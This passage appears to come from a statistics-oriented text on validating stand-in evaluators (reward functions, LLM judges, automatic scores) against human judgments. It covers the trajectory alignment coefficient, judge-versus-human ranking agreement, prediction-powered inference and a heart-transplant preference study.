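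The coefficient counts every disagreement equally, however serious it is. A reward that wrongly ranked staying parked above a safe trip, but otherwise agreed with the person, would also get 0.67. The first reward favours a car that takes a 10% risk of crashing, and the second favours a car that never moves.

Unlike the EPIC and STARC distances, the coefficient doesn't require a known true reward. Potential shaping doesn't affect it either, provided the trajectories in each pair start in the same situation. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking trajectories that show clearly different behaviour. In their test, coefficients based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with those based on 1,200. But the task was a grid of only 16 squares, and a more complex task might need many more trajectories.

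Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning took part in a test of the coefficient's usefulness. They saw 12 trajectories ranked by a "domain expert", then repeatedly chose between two reward functions for an agent that had to find food and water. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that produced better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw each function's coefficient, and to 95% when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. They also found the task less demanding when they had the coefficient.

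However, the researchers generated the ranking from the task's own performance measure rather than getting it from an expert, and used the same measure to decide which choices were correct. A reward function that matched the ranking was therefore likely to be the right answer. The study shows that the coefficient is easier to use than a raw formula, but it doesn't test how well the coefficient reflects an expert's judgment.

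A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human judgments. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and chose the better clip in each. Eleven practitioners then adjusted the eight weights of a reward function to match that researcher's preferences. Six saw the coefficient after every change, while the other five saw only the clips' total rewards. Agents trained on the first group's final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the second group. The difference was significant on a one-sided test, but the standard errors were 18 and 20 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

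The researchers could measure success by the landing rate, which didn't depend on the coefficient. Without such a measure, they would have needed fresh pairs, because pairs used to adjust the weights for a higher coefficient can't also be used to test them.

### Agreeing on comparisons and agreeing on methods

A stand-in can agree with people on most comparisons and still pick the wrong method. Suppose methods X and Y each recommend one timetable per town for 1,000 towns, and people would prefer X's in 520 of them.

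| Judge | Agreement with people | X wins | Y wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 520 | 480 |
| Stand-in with 100 errors, all in Y's favour | 90% | 420 | 580 |
| Stand-in with 150 errors each way | 70% | 520 | 480 |

The first stand-in picks the wrong method even though it makes only a third as many errors as the second, because its errors favour Y while the second's cancel out. This could happen if, for instance, the first stand-in left out evening services and Y saved money by cutting them. When the methods are this close, 21 errors in Y's favour are enough to reverse the result, even though the stand-in would still match people's judgements 97.9% of the time.

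In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) measured both kinds of agreement on the same data. They had five language models judge 4,000 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' replies, and used the verdicts to rank the nine chatbots. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on single votes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

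| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Kendall correlation with people's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

All the judges agreed poorly with individual votes, but two ranked the chatbots almost as people did. Han and Kim predicted before the study that the median rank correlation would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67. These correlations are imprecise because there were only nine chatbots. GPT-6 Luna did worst here, but when it played students in TutorDuel, it matched the researchers' judgments about as well as the researchers matched each other's. A stand-in that works on one task therefore needs to be checked again before it is used on another.

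Collecting more verdicts didn't correct a judge's bias. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of chatbots where people had a fairly clear favourite. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably picked that favourite in 22 pairs. GPT-6 Luna failed to reliably pick it in 16 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts.

Researchers without human votes often check one judge against another. Haiku and Flash-Lite led to the same conclusions, including the same one mistake, so using both was no better than using one. Keeping only the conclusions that GPT-6 Luna shared with either of them removed most of Luna's mistakes but left a conclusion for only eight of 23 pairs. Without human votes, a researcher could not have known which judge was making most of the mistakes.

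Plain accuracy can also be a poor guide when most options are acceptable. If 95% are acceptable, a judge that accepts everything is right 95% of the time but can't distinguish between methods. Balanced accuracy averages the share of acceptable options that a judge accepts and the share of unacceptable ones that it rejects, so this judge would score 50%. In simulations in *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), selecting a judge by balanced accuracy found the best one for ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.

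### Correcting a large sample with a small one

A biased stand-in can still be useful if the researcher can measure its bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large sample marked only by a stand-in with a small one marked by both the stand-in and people:

corrected average = stand-in's average on the large sample − (stand-in's average on the small sample − people's average on the small sample)

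The part in brackets estimates the bias. Survey statisticians already knew this technique for simple averages as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients.

Suppose 80% of 1,000 recommendations are acceptable according to a score. In a separate random sample of 100, 80 are acceptable according to the score, but people accept only 70. They reject 12 of those 80 and accept 2 of the other 20. Subtracting the sample's 10-point difference from the original 80% gives a corrected estimate of 80 − (80 − 70) = 70%.

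With n recommendations in the small sample and N in the large one, the standard error is

√(variance of (score − people) / n + variance of score / N)

If "acceptable" counts as 1 and "unacceptable" as 0, the score's label minus people's label is 1 in 12 cases, −1 in two and 0 in the other 86. The variance of this difference is 0.14 − 0.1² = 0.13, and the variance of the score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error is therefore √(0.13/100 + 0.16/1,000), or about 3.8 percentage points.

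The 100 human judgments alone would also give 70%, but with a standard error of 4.6 points. Reducing that to 3.8 points without the score would take about 144 human judgments, so the score's 1,000 extra marks add as much precision as about 44 more human judgments. Even unlimited marks from the score would add only as much as about 62, because the small human sample would still limit the precision. Using the score alone would give 80% with a standard error of 1.3 points, but that estimate would be wrong.

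The method makes no assumption about how accurate the stand-in is, but it has other conditions:

- Both samples must come at random from the same population. People's judgments of easy cases, or of another method's recommendations, could give the wrong correction.
- The researcher must fix the score without using the human judgments that will correct it. If she tuned it on those 100 answers, it would probably make fewer errors there than elsewhere. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) offers a way to use the same labels for both training and correction.
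- The standard error formula relies on samples large enough for a normal approximation.

A poor stand-in can make the estimate worse. If the score's marks had the same averages but no relation to people's judgments, the standard error would rise to 6.2 points. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the stand-in's marks by a number λ, chosen according to the marks' quality. The estimate uses only the human judgments at λ = 0 and matches the original method at λ = 1. In the example, the best λ is about 0.68, which lowers the standard error from 3.8 to 3.6 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the stand-in is biased.

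*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) also applies the correction to survey answers simulated by language models. But Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues that such corrections can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when a judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates.

The same correction can help compare methods. Suppose a researcher has the biased stand-in's verdicts on 1,000 towns, with X winning 42%, and asks people about another 100. If the stand-in makes errors at the same rate on those 100, the corrected share for X is 52%, with a standard error of 3.4 points. The correction removes Y's false lead, but X's share is so close to 50% that the researcher would need many more human judgments to show that X is ahead.

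### The heart transplant study

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, based their evaluation on people's comparisons from the start. This is the heart transplant study described earlier. Each question showed two sets of results for the US allocation system, with six outcomes:

- years of life gained per donor heart
- survival on the waiting list
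- the share of waiting patients who receive a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the distance each heart travels

Participants could choose either set or answer "too close to call". Earlier studies had often asked which of two patients should get an organ. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this question confuses means with ends, and that people should instead judge what the system achieves.

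The researchers first tested how well several ways of choosing questions recovered random linear utilities, including a test with noisy answers. In the study with people, each participant finished with ten random questions reserved for testing. The learned utilities predicted 75.8% of these answers correctly, or 80.0% excluding answers of "too close to call". Most errors were on close comparisons. Excusing errors where the predicted utilities differed by no more than 0.1 raised accuracy to 91.2%.

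Ten questions per person are too few to show whose utility fits well. The standard deviation of accuracy across participants was 16.3 points, but chance alone would produce about 13.5 even if every utility were equally accurate.

The sample was small and unrepresentative. Zilberstein and colleagues recruited from academic communities. Of the 48 people who started, 26 finished. Of those who finished, 14 had doctorates and 15 lived in the US Northeast. The demographic data don't show whether any of them were transplant patients or clinicians, the groups with the most direct stake in the policy.

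The test questions also used random hypothetical outcomes, not the results of the policies the researchers later compared. Nobody asked the participants which policy's results they preferred. The earlier figures of 95% and 66% of the best attainable utility therefore depend on the elicited weights.

The published outcomes allow a partial check. The new policy did better than the current one on five of the six outcomes and worse on distance, at 731 miles per heart compared with 610. Someone with a linear utility would prefer the current policy only if they weighted distance at least 2.7 times as heavily as years of life gained, on the study's scales. On average, participants weighted distance about a ninth as heavily as life years, so errors in the weights are unlikely to explain the new policy's advantage over the current one.

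But a policy that gave each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years reached 92% without using the elicited preferences. The benefit of eliciting them lies mostly in the last three percentage points, where the exact weights matter more. Showing participants the unlabeled results of all three policies would test that benefit directly.

### When people's answers are unstable

All of these checks use people's answers as the standard. Asking participants the same question more than once would show how consistent their answers are. Zilberstein and colleagues report no repeated questions, so it is unclear how many of the prediction errors come from the linear utility and how many from participants' inconsistency.

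Han and Kim had the same problem. The three cheaper judges all gave a clear verdict on 2,351 pairs of replies. All three disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of these pairs, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have made an unusual choice that any sensible judge would reject. A single vote isn't enough to tell which. But across the 23 pairs of chatbots where the votes showed a significant favourite, the three judges reached the same wrong conclusion on only one, which suggests that unusual votes account for a good part of the disagreement.

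*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) derives conditions under which errors in human ratings do not change the ranking of the LLM judges that stand in for people. These conditions held in the paper's experiments, where the differences between judges were unrelated to the human errors. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the human raters could look better than it is.

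Asking people the same question twice is less informative if they form their preferences while answering. A participant may change her answer because she was careless, or because the first question made her think. Researchers can't tell which from the second answer, so they also can't tell whether a stand-in that matches only one of her answers is right.

More data won't help either when people's answers depend on how the question is asked, as the casino visitors' answers did. If one stand-in were corrected against their choices and another against the prices they gave, more data would make both estimates more precise, but the two would still conflict.
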